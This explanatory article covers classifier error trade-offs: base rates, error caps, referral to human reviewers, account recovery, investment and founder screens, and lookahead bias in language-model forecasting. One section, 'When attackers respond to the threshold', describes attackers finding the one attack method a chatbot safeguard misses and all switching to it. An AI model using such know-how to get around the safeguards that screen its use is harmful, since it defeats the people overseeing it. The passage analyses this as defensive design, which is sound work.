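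### What rarity does to precision

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are attacks. Its safeguard has 99% recall and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. It catches 99 attacks and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so its precision is just under 1%. Its accuracy is 99.9%, lower than the 99.999% accuracy of a safeguard that flags nothing.

The safeguard may still be well worth having. If a wrongful refusal costs 1 and a missed attack costs 10,000, the safeguard reduces the total cost from 1,000,000 to 20,000, half from false alarms and half from the one missed attack. On average, a flagged request has about a 1% chance of being an attack, which is 100 times the blocking threshold. Low precision becomes a serious problem when people have to check the alarms. At five minutes per alarm, they would spend more than 800 hours finding 99 attacks.

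Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, discussed the base-rate fallacy in relation to systems that watch computer networks for intruders. People commit this fallacy when they ignore how rare something is in judging the evidence for it. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

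Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions, each affecting 10 records. The table shows what share of alarms would be real.

| Harmless records wrongly flagged | Share of intrusion records flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | About 2% |

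Losing almost a third of the detections lowers precision by only eight percentage points, but a hundredfold increase in the false-positive rate makes nearly every alarm false. Axelsson concluded that a detection system's performance is limited by how well it suppresses false alarms.

It is less certain how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. Attackers can benefit from that, and Axelsson repeats old advice to try defeating a burglar alarm during normal working hours, when staff are used to false alarms and less likely to react. Several of the detectors Axelsson reviewed had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high for the imagined installation, although the best came close to the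 target. Those detectors date from the 1990s, but the same arithmetic applies whenever positives are rare.

Precision alone is a poor target. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006) point out in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* that precision is highest when the false-positive rate goes to zero, even if recall also goes to zero. A detector that flags only the most obvious intrusion in a year can have perfect precision while missing all the others.

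### Capping one kind of error

An operator who cannot put a price on mistakes can set a limit on one kind and minimise the other. Statisticians call this Neyman–Pearson classification, after the same approach in hypothesis testing. In symbols, the goal is to

minimise R₁(f) subject to R₀(f) ≤ α

where f is the classifier, R₀ is the rate of the more serious error, R₁ is the rate of the other error and α is the cap. Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, name as its advantage over the cost rule that nobody has to specify costs. That suits medical screening, where, as Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, notes, harms such as anxiety and pain are hard to price.

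A cap on misses still implies how costly a miss is relative to a false alarm. In the bell-curve example from the first section, with positives centred on +2 and negatives on −2, capping misses at 1% puts the threshold at about −0.33 and the false-positive rate at 4.7%. If 10% of cases are positive, a case at the threshold has a 2.9% chance of being positive, so the cap amounts to treating a miss as 33 times as costly as a false alarm. If one case in 100,000 is positive, the ratio is about 370,000. An operator who chooses 1% because it sounds strict may not think a miss is that much worse than a false alarm.

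A threshold that meets the cap on existing data may not meet it on new data. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each and, for each one, chose the threshold at which the observed error rate was just within a 5% cap. The true error rate was above 5% about half the time. Cross-validation, which repeatedly tests on held-back parts of the data, did no better.

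Their remedy is to leave a safety margin. To cap false positives, the operator holds back n negative cases, sorts their scores from lowest to highest and puts the threshold at the k-th score. The true rate exceeds α only if at least k of the n scores fall below the level that would give a rate of exactly α. Each score does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance of breaking the cap is at most

Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n−j), summed over j from k to n

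where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. The operator picks the smallest k that brings this chance below a chosen tolerance δ. Even the highest score, k = n, leaves a chance of (1 − α)^n, so the method needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) cases.

Capping the false-positive rate at 5% with 95% confidence requires 59 held-back harmless requests. A 1% cap requires 299, and a 0.1% cap requires 2,995. Harmless requests are plentiful, so an operator can easily guarantee a low false-positive rate. The same method applies to misses, but attacks are scarce, and with 100 held-back attacks it cannot guarantee a miss rate below about 3%.

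Tong and colleagues also applied the method to forecasts of mass killings by governments, where 60 of 6,365 observations were positive. They suggested that capping the miss rate at 20%, with 90% confidence, might be reasonable for political scientists who could accept false alarms in up to 40% of negative cases. At those rates, about 2% of the warnings would be correct.

In Huang's simulations, when the same data determined both the model and a threshold meant to achieve 95% recall, recall on new data fell below 95% on average. Huang attributes this to over-optimism, because the fitting process favours models that happen to do well on the training cases. Huang proposes estimating the bias by fitting on one half of the data and testing on the other, then adjusting the threshold. Tong and colleagues assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the held-back cases, so their guarantee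 does not cover an attacker who changes methods.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A classifier does not have to decide every case. With a reject option, it can decline to decide and pass the case to a person. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state the rule that Chow published in 1970: decline when even the better of the two decisions has an expected cost higher than the cost of declining. If a review costs C(R), the classifier should send a case to a reviewer when

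C(R) / C(FN) < p < 1 − C(R) / C(FP)

Suppose that reviewing a chatbot request costs a fifth as much as wrongly refusing it, and that a miss still costs 10,000 times as much as a wrongful refusal. The safeguard should then allow requests with a chance of harm below 0.002%, block those above 80% and send the rest to a reviewer. Without reviewers, it would block everything above 0.01%, including many harmless requests that a reviewer could allow.

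This assumes that the reviewer always gets the answer right. A reviewer who can ask for proof of identity may come close, but an investor cannot know for certain whether a startup will succeed, however much research they do. Further research is therefore better treated as a way to improve p, and it is worth doing only if the result could change the decision.

*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) considers operators who cannot assign a cost to a review but can review only a limited share of cases. Franc and colleagues cover this version too, along with one in which the classifier decides as many cases as possible while keeping its error on them below a cap. They prove that all these versions lead to the same strategy of ranking cases by the expected cost of deciding them automatically and sending those above a cutoff to a person, though the cutoff differs between versions.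 If reviewers can handle 500 requests a day, they should get the 500 with the highest expected cost.

The ranking depends on good probability estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when those estimates are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

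Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons for a classifier to decline to classify a case. The case may be ambiguous, because similar cases in the training data belonged to both classes, or novel, because it resembles nothing in the training data. Inputs built to mislead the classifier can be novel, as can readings from a broken sensor. A classifier's confidence mostly reflects ambiguity. Most common classifiers learn the boundary between the classes but not which inputs are unusual, so they can be confidently wrong about a novel case. Detecting novel cases requires a separate model of normal inputs.

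### Account recovery

Account recovery combines these methods. A classifier weighs the evidence that people give of who they are and decides whether to let them in. Bursztein (2018), in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, argues that letting a hacker in is not an option, so the classifier should be cautious and turn away more legitimate owners. (Bursztein calls a hacker who gets in a false positive. Here, where an attack is the positive, it is a false negative.)

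No classifier can make break-ins impossible without refusing everyone, so the operator has to choose a break-in rate to accept. Bursztein illustrates the choice with invented figures. Refusing 0.3% of owners lets in 0.3% of thieves, refusing 0.2% lets in 0.42%, and refusing 0.1% lets in 2%. Suppose that one claim in 100 comes from a thief. Among 100,000 claims, moving from the first setting to the second spares 99 owners and lets in 1.2 more thieves on average, which is worthwhile only if a break-in does less harm than about 83 wrongful refusals. Moving from the second to the third spares another 99 owners but lets in 15.8 more thieves, so a break-in would have to do less harm than about six refusals. Since a thief can take everything in the account and a refused owner can usually try another way, the first setting looks best.

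Gmail's spam filter makes the opposite trade-off, because its users would rather delete some spam than lose an important message. Bursztein reports that the filter wrongly sent 0.05% of good email to the spam folder and let 0.1% of spam into inboxes.

Bursztein recommends human review for doubtful, high-stakes cases, and appeals and in-product warnings for the remaining mistakes. These measures change the costs in the formula. A quick appeal reduces the harm of a wrongful refusal, so the operator can set a lower threshold. A waiting period during which the owner gets a warning could also reduce the harm of a break-in, because the owner has time to stop it.

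### When attackers respond to the threshold

The cost rule assumes that the operator's choice of threshold does not affect the probability that a case is positive. An attacker who studies the classifier can make that assumption false. Suppose the 100 attacks on the chatbot use 100 different methods, and the safeguard misses one of them. If the attackers find out which one and all switch to it, recall falls from 99% to zero, although the classifier has not changed. The total cost rises from 20,000 to 1,010,000, slightly more than having no safeguard would cost, because the false alarms continue.

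The safeguard remains useful if only some attackers learn about the gap. When half of the attacks use the gap, recall is about 50% and the safeguard still prevents nearly half of the total cost. Its benefits exceed its costs until about 99% of attacks use the gap, though that offers little reassurance where a single successful attack would be catastrophic.

Elkan's correction for a new base rate does not help here, because it assumes the positives still look the same. The missed method keeps its low score even after everyone has switched to it, so a rule that sends uncertain cases to reviewers also lets it through. A separate detector of unusual inputs may catch it, but attackers can study that detector too. Gilmer and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner broke many detectors proposed for this purpose.

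Closing the gap may require blocking many harmless requests. Suppose the safeguard cannot distinguish attacks that use the missed method from 500,000 harmless requests, such as ordinary chemistry questions. If there is one attack among them, the chance that a given request is harmful is 0.0002%, and under the cost rule the operator should allow them all. Once all 100 attacks use this method, the chance is 0.02%, and the operator should block them all. If the operator blocks them and the attackers move elsewhere, the chance falls to zero and the operator should allow them again. The rule gives no stable decision here because each decision changes the probability used to make the next one.

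Cárdenas and colleagues warn that an intruder will start by violating a detector's assumptions, so they look for the detector that performs best against the worst type of attack rather than on average. By the same method, the chatbot's operator would compare whole policies, each under the attack that does it the most damage. Leaving the gap open could cost 1,010,000. Blocking the chemistry questions costs about 510,000 if the attackers have no other way through, but about 1,510,000 if they do. The choice between the two policies therefore depends on the worst input that the threat model permits.

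## Testing whether an investment screen predicts well enough

Before fees, Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund gained an average of 66% a year from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of the firm, reportedly told a friend that Medallion was right on only 50.75% of its trades. *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020) takes this figure from Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market*, and Renaissance declined to comment. Whether or not the figure is accurate, simple arithmetic shows how such a small edge could be enough.

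Suppose the bets are independent, and each wins or loses one unit with a 50.75% chance of winning. The average gain per bet is 0.5075 − 0.4925 = 0.015 units, with a standard deviation of almost exactly 1. The expected total gain grows in proportion to the number of bets, but the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of that number.

| Bets | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Chance of losing money |
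|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 10 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 150 | 100 | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 1,000 | Practically zero |

Profit also depends on the sizes of the wins and losses. At this hit rate, losses only 3.1% larger than the wins would wipe out the profit. A startup screen can be wrong far more often, because a success pays so much that a startup with a 3.2% chance of succeeding can be worth funding.

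Telling this much skill from luck takes a long record. After n bets, the measured hit rate has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, so a rate of 50.75% is two standard errors above 50% only after about 17,800 bets. Medallion makes millions of trades, but most investors will never make that many.

### Correlated bets

In 1989 Richard Grinold published a general version of this arithmetic, the fundamental law of active management:

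IR ≈ IC × √N

IR, the information ratio, is the expected return above a benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. IC, the information coefficient, measures skill per bet as the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. N is the number of independent bets, usually per year. For even-money bets that are about as likely to go either way, IC is twice the hit rate minus 1. Mercer's figure gives an IC of 0.015, so a million bets give an IR of 15.

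An investor with half the skill needs four times as many bets to do as well. An investor who makes 20 bets a year needs an information coefficient of 0.11 to reach an information ratio of 0.5, which means being right on about 55.6% of even-money bets.

The law depends heavily on the word "independent". If every pair of bets has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is N + N(N − 1)ρ instead of N. The bets are then worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

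N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

A million bets with a correlation of 0.001 between them are equivalent to only about 1,000 independent bets. The expected gain is still 15,000, but the correlation raises the standard deviation from 1,000 to about 31,600 and lowers the information ratio from 15 to about 0.5. If the total is roughly normally distributed, the chance of losing money is about 32%. Adding more bets hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent bets can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, and that limit is 1,000 here.

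Detecting a correlation of 0.001 by comparing two bets would take about four million joint outcomes, enough to put it two standard errors above zero. The correlation is much easier to see in the portfolio as a whole. If daily profits vary far more than they would if the bets were independent, the bets are correlated. Medallion holds some stocks long (to profit if they rise) and others short (to profit if they fall), which removes much of the correlation that comes from the whole market moving together.

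### How much to stake on each bet

The error rate that an investor can tolerate also depends on the size of the bets. John Kelly's 1956 rule gives the stake that makes capital grow fastest in the long run. If an investor stakes a fraction f of their capital on an even-money bet with a probability p of winning, the average growth in the logarithm of capital is

g(f) = p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

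This is highest at f = 2p − 1, which is 1.5% at Mercer's hit rate. The table shows the median result of starting with $100 and making 10,000 such bets one after another.

| Stake per bet | Median capital at the end |
|---|---|
| 0.75% | $233 |
| 1.5% | $308 |
| 3% | $100 |
| 5% | $0.67 |

The hit rate is the same in every row. At a 5% stake, the average result is about $180,000, but nearly all of that comes from a few extremely lucky runs, and the typical investor loses over 99% of their money.

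An investor who overestimates their skill will stake too much under this rule. If the true hit rate is 50.375%, a stake of 1.5% is twice the best one, and the median capital does not grow. Yet it takes about 71,000 bets to tell 50.375% from 50.75% at two standard errors. Many investors therefore stake less than the formula recommends. The table shows that halving the stake lowers the growth rate by only a quarter.

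An investor who makes 100 independent bets at once can stake about 1.5% of their capital on each, for a total of 150%, which requires borrowing. Zuckerman told Whyte that plentiful, cheap borrowing was an overlooked part of Medallion's success. If the bets instead have a correlation of just 0.01, the best stake falls by half, to about 0.75%.

### Forecasting stock returns

*Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2018) provided the standard evidence that machine learning can find small edges like this in public data. The study covered nearly 30,000 American stocks from 1957 to 2016 and used more than 900 signals built from each company's characteristics, its industry and the state of the economy. The most useful signals were a stock's recent price trends, how easily it trades and how much its price varies.

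Their best methods, decision trees and neural networks, had a monthly R² (the share of the variation in returns that the forecasts explain) of 0.33% to 0.40% on data not used in training. An R² of 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. If forecasts and returns both followed bell curves, a model with that correlation would get the direction right about 52% of the time.

Gu and colleagues then simulated a portfolio that bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and bet against the tenth with the lowest. They calculated its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the interest on cash, divided by the standard deviation of that return. With neural network forecasts, the annual ratio was 1.35 when stocks were weighted in proportion to company size and 2.45 when they were weighted equally. A simple model with three signals had ratios of 0.61 and 0.83. By Grinold's law,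 a ratio of 2.45 with a correlation of 0.06 implies roughly 1,500 independent bets a year, probably far fewer than the number of positions the portfolio took.

An investor at the time may not have been able to earn these returns, because many of the signals came from academic papers published years after the start of the test period, so the model benefited from later research on which signals work. Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning from a “Universe” of signals*, avoided this problem by starting from more than 18,000 signals constructed mechanically from financial statements, without regard to which ones later became famous. Over 1987–2019, boosted trees (a method that combines many small decision trees) gave a Sharpe ratio of 1.02 with equal amounts in each stock and 0.30 with amounts in proportion to company size. The corresponding figures in Gu and colleagues' study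 were 1.73 and 0.81. If annual returns are roughly normally distributed, a strategy with a ratio of 1.02 does worse than cash in about 15% of years, and one with a ratio of 0.30 in about 38%.

To check whether their own methods caused the gap, Li and colleagues ran them on two collections of published signals. The ratios for equal-weighted portfolios rose to between 2.21 and 3.64, so most of the gap came from the choice of inputs. The published signals aren't necessarily flukes, since Li and colleagues cite an estimate that publication bias inflates the signals' returns by only about 12%. But an investor in 1990 could not have known which signals to choose.

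Investing without hindsight was still profitable. When Li and colleagues ranked the 18,000 signals each year by past performance, then invested in the best tenth and bet against the worst tenth, the ratios were 1.60 and 1.17. This crude method beat machine learning on the same data, which suggests that a flexible model can lose much of its advantage when it must search so many weak signals.

Other simulations have shown better results. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes one in which a machine-learning analyst adjusted the portfolios of human fund managers and beat 93% of them over 30 years. The analyst was initially trained on market data from 1980 to 1990, but investors in 1990 probably could not have built it.

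Funds investing real money have had more modest success. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, found that hedge funds using AI outperformed others in the early years, but that this advantage declined over time, even among the first funds to adopt AI. They identified these funds partly from over 116,000 regulatory filings made between 2012 and 2024, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*. Returns at the AI funds also moved together less than returns at other hedge funds, contrary to the worry that everyone's models would pick the same stocks.

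### Language models as stock pickers

Language models make the hindsight problem worse because their training data may include the outcomes they are supposed to predict. A current model's training data covers how markets moved in March 2020, for example, so its simulated trades for that month prove little (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). In McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a teacher describes a student project in which a language model predicted the 2023 rise of the chipmaker Nvidia almost perfectly. When the students moved the test just past the end of the model's training data, its performance collapsed.

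*DatedGPT* (2026) compares models whose training data end before the test period with similar models trained on data from that period. Knowledge of the period raised the Sharpe ratio of one model's stock picks from 3.20 to 3.65 and that of another from 0.86 to 1.46, but a third family of models showed no such pattern. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) attributes a non-trivial share of language models' apparent skill in finance to memorisation. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites a study in which much of the outperformance vanished after the researchers controlled for memorisation and for survivorship bias, the error of testing only on companies that survived.

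The cleanest remedy is to record forecasts before the outcomes exist. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), two researchers at Spain's securities regulator, did this in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* with four chatbots and the 35 stocks of the main Spanish index. At the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked the chatbots to score every stock, then simulated buying the five highest-scoring stocks and betting against the five lowest.

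When asked a simple question, the chatbots were right 55.4% of the time about whether a stock would beat the index. That is far above Mercer's 50.75%, but the portfolios beat the index by only 0.35% a month, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. One reason may be that a correct call on a tiny move raises accuracy as much as a correct call on a huge one. Detailed instructions raised accuracy to 57.9% and the excess return to 2.24% a month. When people also corrected the chatbots' errors, accuracy fell to 57.1% but the excess return rose to 3.04% a month.

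The last result gives a monthly information ratio of 0.68, or about 2.4 annualized, which would be extraordinary if it lasted, but ten months is too short to tell whether it would. With detailed instructions, ChatGPT was right on 34% of stocks in its worst month and 71% in its best, a range of 37 percentage points. If its calls on the 35 stocks were independent, the range over ten months would typically be about 26 points, so the calls probably tended to succeed or fail together. The human corrections could also continue after the day the simulated trades began, though the researchers used only information from before the month started.

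*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on large American companies. The models could look up prices, indicators and news from before a given date, then had to forecast a stock's return over the next 1 to 126 trading days. A forecast in the wrong direction scored zero, and one in the right direction scored up to 100, depending on how close it was to the actual return. On 396 tasks, GLM-5.3 averaged 52.4, Claude Fable 5 48.0 and GPT-5.6 45.5. A simple momentum rule, which assumes that recent price trends will continue, averaged 42.0.

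The models' average scores hide a steep decline on decisions made between March and June 2026. GPT-5.6 fell to 38.6, Claude Fable 5 to 36.2, and GLM-5.3, which had averaged about 64 on the earlier tasks, to 28.1. The momentum rule still scored 42.5. All three models came out in June 2026 or later, so their training data may have included the outcomes of many earlier tasks. Memorizing those outcomes would explain the decline, though the scores alone do not prove it. Guo and colleagues also trained two smaller models from versions released before the first test date, and those models' scores fell by only two or three points.

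Even the later scores overstate how well the models would predict for an investor. Guo and colleagues kept only the tasks in which the evidence available at the time pointed towards what then happened, and no investor can know in advance which tasks those are. When they used all 412 candidate tasks from the last period instead of the selected 130, the momentum rule scored 28.3, ahead of GPT-5.6 at 26.6, Claude Fable 5 at 25.3 and GLM-5.3 at 19.3. Only the larger of their own trained models beat the momentum rule, with 35.2. They did not measure profit after trading costs, so it is unclear whether even that model would make money.

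Other trials are no more encouraging. ThinkAdvisor reports that AI models mostly lose money in public contests where they trade against each other. Money.ca describes a study in which two trading agents built on language models did not reliably beat the market, and a 55-year-old statistical method had better risk-adjusted returns than they did.

### Picking founders

Startups take years to succeed or fail, so researchers have to rely on past cases. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) contains 9,000 profiles of founders, most of whom started American companies between 2010 and 2018. A founder counts as a success if the company went public or sold at a valuation above $500 million, or raised more than $500 million, and as a failure if the company initially raised between $100,000 and $4 million but had no sale, public offering or substantial further funding within eight years. The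 data contain 810 successes, or 9%, compared with 1.9% in the market, because the researchers chose a higher share to make the results more stable.

A model sees the startup's industry and the founder's education, previous jobs and previous exits (companies they sold or took public). It then predicts success or failure, and its predictions receive an F0.5 score, which combines precision and recall:

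F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

With TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives, the same formula is

F0.5 = 1.25 TP / (1.25 TP + FP + 0.25 FN)

A false positive counts four times as much as a missed success in the score's denominator. Chen and colleagues justify this by saying that false positives cost venture investors more, which is debatable given how much a missed success can cost. The emphasis on precision makes more sense for a fund that can afford only a few investments. A screen that flagged every founder would score 11.0%.

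The table gives the results for nine language models, though newer models have since overtaken all of them. The last column shows what their precision would be at the market's 1.9% base rate.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Precision at 1.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 25.1% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.6% | 8.4% | 22.1% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.5% | 10.1% | 21.2% | 7.6% |
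| o3 | 42.4% | 7.0% | 20.9% | 12.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 17.2% | 59.0% | 20.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 16.9% | 48.6% | 19.4% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 16.2% | 18.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 15.1% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 11.8% | 22.1% |

Among the 9,000 founders, GPT-4o correctly flagged about 131 of the 810 successes and wrongly flagged about 320 of the 8,190 failures, a false-positive rate of 3.9%. If it screened 10,000 founders in the market, of whom 190 would succeed, the same recall and false-positive rate would lead it to flag about 31 successes and 383 failures, a precision of 7.4%. According to Chen and colleagues, leading venture firms achieve 5.6%, and the startup programme Y Combinator 3.2%.

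Chen and colleagues made their own comparison by scaling precision in proportion to the base rate, which gives 29.1% × 1.9/9, or 6.1%, for GPT-4o. This assumes that the model improves on the base rate by the same factor, 3.2, in both populations. But precision can't exceed 100%, so the largest possible improvement is 11 times the base rate when 9% of founders succeed and 53 times when 1.9% do. The ratio of recall to the false-positive rate, about 4.15 for GPT-4o, does not depend on the base rate. GPT-4o's precision therefore rises from 3.2 times the base rate at 9% to 3.9 times at 1.9%, and the multiple approaches 4.15 as successes become rarer.

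The same mistake in the other direction overstates the precision of human investors. Proportional scaling turns the leading firms' 5.6% into 26.5% on the benchmark, while the correct conversion gives about 23.2%. Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, use 23.0%. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that precision does not scale linearly. *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026) makes a larger error when it describes a model with 25.1% precision on the benchmark as roughly 13 times better than the average venture fund in the real world. That figure appears to come from dividing the benchmark precision by the market's 1.9% base rate, which mixes the two populations. At the market's base rate, the model's precision would be about 6.2%, or 3.2 times the average.

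We can't yet conclude that GPT-4o picks startups better than leading venture firms. The conversion assumes that successes and failures in the market look like those in the benchmark, but a company that sold for $100 million fits neither of the benchmark's definitions. Venture firms also see only some startups and have to compete for the best ones. And the models were trained on text written after many of these companies had succeeded or failed, so even a model that does not recognise a founder may use information about which industries did well after 2010.

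Chen and colleagues removed names, places and dates from the founders' profiles and grouped other details into broad ranges so that models would not recognise the founders. This cut the share of successful founders that a model with web search could identify from 77% to 15%. Without web search, the share fell from 17% to about 1%. When the profiles were less thoroughly anonymised, GPT-4o's F0.5 rose from 25.1% to 36.4% and o3's from 20.9% to 39.6%. The extra detail in those profiles may explain some of the increase, but the researchers suspect that recognition explains more of it.

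More specialised systems have since scored higher. *When Career Data Runs Out* (Ihlamur, 2026) reports that Verifiable-RL, a language model trained on the task, led the leaderboard in April 2026 with 36.6%. Policy Induction, in which a language model writes and revises an investment policy, scored 34.0%. But a model with a high F0.5 is not necessarily the best choice for a fund. DeepSeek-V3, last in the table, flagged only 42 founders, and 24 of them succeeded. A fund that makes 20 investments a year might prefer that list to GPT-4o's longer and less accurate one, although with only 42 cases, the true precision could easily be 15 percentage points lower.

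### Overfitting, trading costs and overrated picks

Like leaked information, overfitting can make a screen fail without anyone attacking it. Overfitting means learning accidental patterns in past data. When Gu and colleagues fitted an ordinary linear regression to all their 900-odd signals, its forecasts on new data were much worse than forecasting zero for every stock.

Researchers can also overfit by trying many screens and keeping the best. Suppose someone backtests 100 worthless strategies, simulating each on five years of past data. Each strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio has a standard error of about 0.45. If the strategies are independent, the best measured ratio will be about 1.1 on average, slightly higher than that of Li and colleagues' boosted trees. A reader who sees only the best result can't tell that the strategy is worthless, so a backtest is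 hard to interpret unless the researcher discloses how many others they ran.

Ihlamur ran more than 120 experiments on the public half of the founder data. The final model scored 30.3% on 900 founders set aside for checking and 28.1% on 4,500 that the benchmark's organisers had kept private, a drop that could be due to chance. But a single rule, which flagged anyone who had sold a company or taken one public, scored 28.9% on the same 900 founders. Since 84% of the successful founders in that group had no such history, Ihlamur concludes that career data alone can't improve a screen much further.

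Test data sometimes influence a model without anyone noticing. Mahesh and colleagues had a language model write simple screening rules. By their description, they checked each rule against all 4,500 public founders and then used parts of the same data to test the final model, so the test data had already influenced the choice of rules. One rule applied to people with technical security experience who were starting a security company. About 10 of the roughly 17 founders it covered succeeded, 6.5 times the average rate.

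Trading costs can turn a correct forecast into a loss. Suppose each of Mercer's bets wins or loses 1% of the position. The average gain is then 0.015%, or $1.50 on a $10,000 position, so the strategy loses money if opening and closing the position costs $2. Li and colleagues' boosted trees earned 0.40% a month when the portfolio put more money into larger companies. If a fund replaced all its holdings every month, it would make two trades for each dollar of stocks it had bought and two for each dollar of stocks it had bet against. At 0.1% per trade, those four trades would cost 0.40%, the entire monthly return.

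Trading costs also rise with a fund's size, because large orders move prices. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, told Whyte that many funds with a good idea take on more money and become less profitable. Medallion has been closed to outside money since 1993, and it has paid out enough of its profits to stay at around $10 billion.

A screen also tends to overrate the investments it ranks highest, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Suppose the true expected monthly returns of 1,000 stocks have a standard deviation of 0.5%, and the screen estimates each one with a random error whose standard deviation is 1.5%. The errors average zero across all stocks, but the top-ranked stocks are mostly there because their errors were large and positive. On average, the top 20 have an estimated advantage of 3.8 percentage points over the typical stock and a true advantage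 of about 0.4 points.

The remedy is to shrink every estimate towards the average:

expected true value = average + (estimate − average) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true values and σ that of the errors. In the example, the factor is 0.25 / (0.25 + 2.25), or one tenth. Shrinking all the estimates by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged, so the investor would still buy the same 20 stocks. But an investor who sized the bets by the Kelly rule from the original estimates would stake about ten times too much on them.

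Cautious forecasts are therefore often a good sign. If the best forecasts explain 0.4% of the variation in returns, as in Gu and colleagues' study, they should vary only about 6% as much as the returns. Guo and colleagues count it as a weakness that the leading language models typically forecast moves only about 40% as large as the real ones. It may be a weakness on their selected tasks, where the evidence pointed the right way.

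### How long a live test takes

*A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026) recommends testing over at least one full market cycle, including periods of rising and falling prices, and judging a screen mainly by profits and risk instead of accuracy. It also recommends separating training and test data by date and reporting how often the strategy trades and how much money it can handle.

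Even a well-designed test may take impractically long. After T years, a strategy's average return is about S × √T standard errors above zero, where S is its true annual Sharpe ratio. A strategy with a ratio of 2.45 reaches two standard errors in about eight months, one with a ratio of 1.02 needs nearly four years, and one with a ratio of 0.30 needs 44. The edge may disappear while an investor waits for statistical certainty, as it partly did for the AI hedge funds. It can be reasonable to start earlier with small stakes, as long as the investor can afford the losses if the screen does not work.

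Startup screens take even longer to test. If a screen's true precision is 7.4%, a fund would need the results of more than 600 investments to show, at two standard errors, that this is higher than the leading firms' 5.6%. At 20 investments a year, that would take over 30 years, plus up to eight more for the last companies to succeed or fail. Founders who learn what the screen rewards could change their applications long before then.

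## When companies and borrowers adapt to the screen

A screen built only to predict must also handle deliberately chosen inputs once people learn what raises their scores. Suppose a school finds that pupils from homes with many books do well, and starts counting books in admissions. Parents can then fill an attic with books that nobody reads, making the count a poor predictor of how well their children will do. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, use this example to introduce gaming, which they define as changes that break no rules but give someone an unintended advantage. They connect it to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

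### A lender that anticipates its applicants

Hardt and colleagues model gaming as a contest between two players, who could be a lender and its applicants. It has four steps:

1. The lender publishes a rule f, which gives +1 to the applications it accepts and −1 to those it refuses.
2. An applicant with true features x can change them to y at a cost of c(x, y).
3. The applicant submits Δ(x), the version y that makes f(y) − c(x, y) as large as possible.
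4. The lender scores Pr{ h(x) = f(Δ(x)) }, the share of applicants who get the decision h(x) that their original features deserved.

Going from refusal to acceptance raises f by 2, so applicants change their features only if the cheapest change that would get them accepted costs less than 2. A lender that knows these costs can predict how applicants would respond to each possible rule and publish the rule that makes the fewest mistakes once they have responded.

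This resembles robust error, except that it measures a change by its cost instead of its distance from the original. But robust error counts every harmful change against the classifier, whereas here all applicants want to be approved and some of them should be. When a good borrower raises their score and gets a loan, the borrower and the lender both gain.

### Who pays for a higher cut-off

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, 25 at each whole-number score from 40 to 79 on a scale of 0 to 100. Everyone with a true score of 60 or more would repay, and nobody else would. A loan is worth $200 to each applicant and each extra point costs $19, so applicants will buy up to 10 points.

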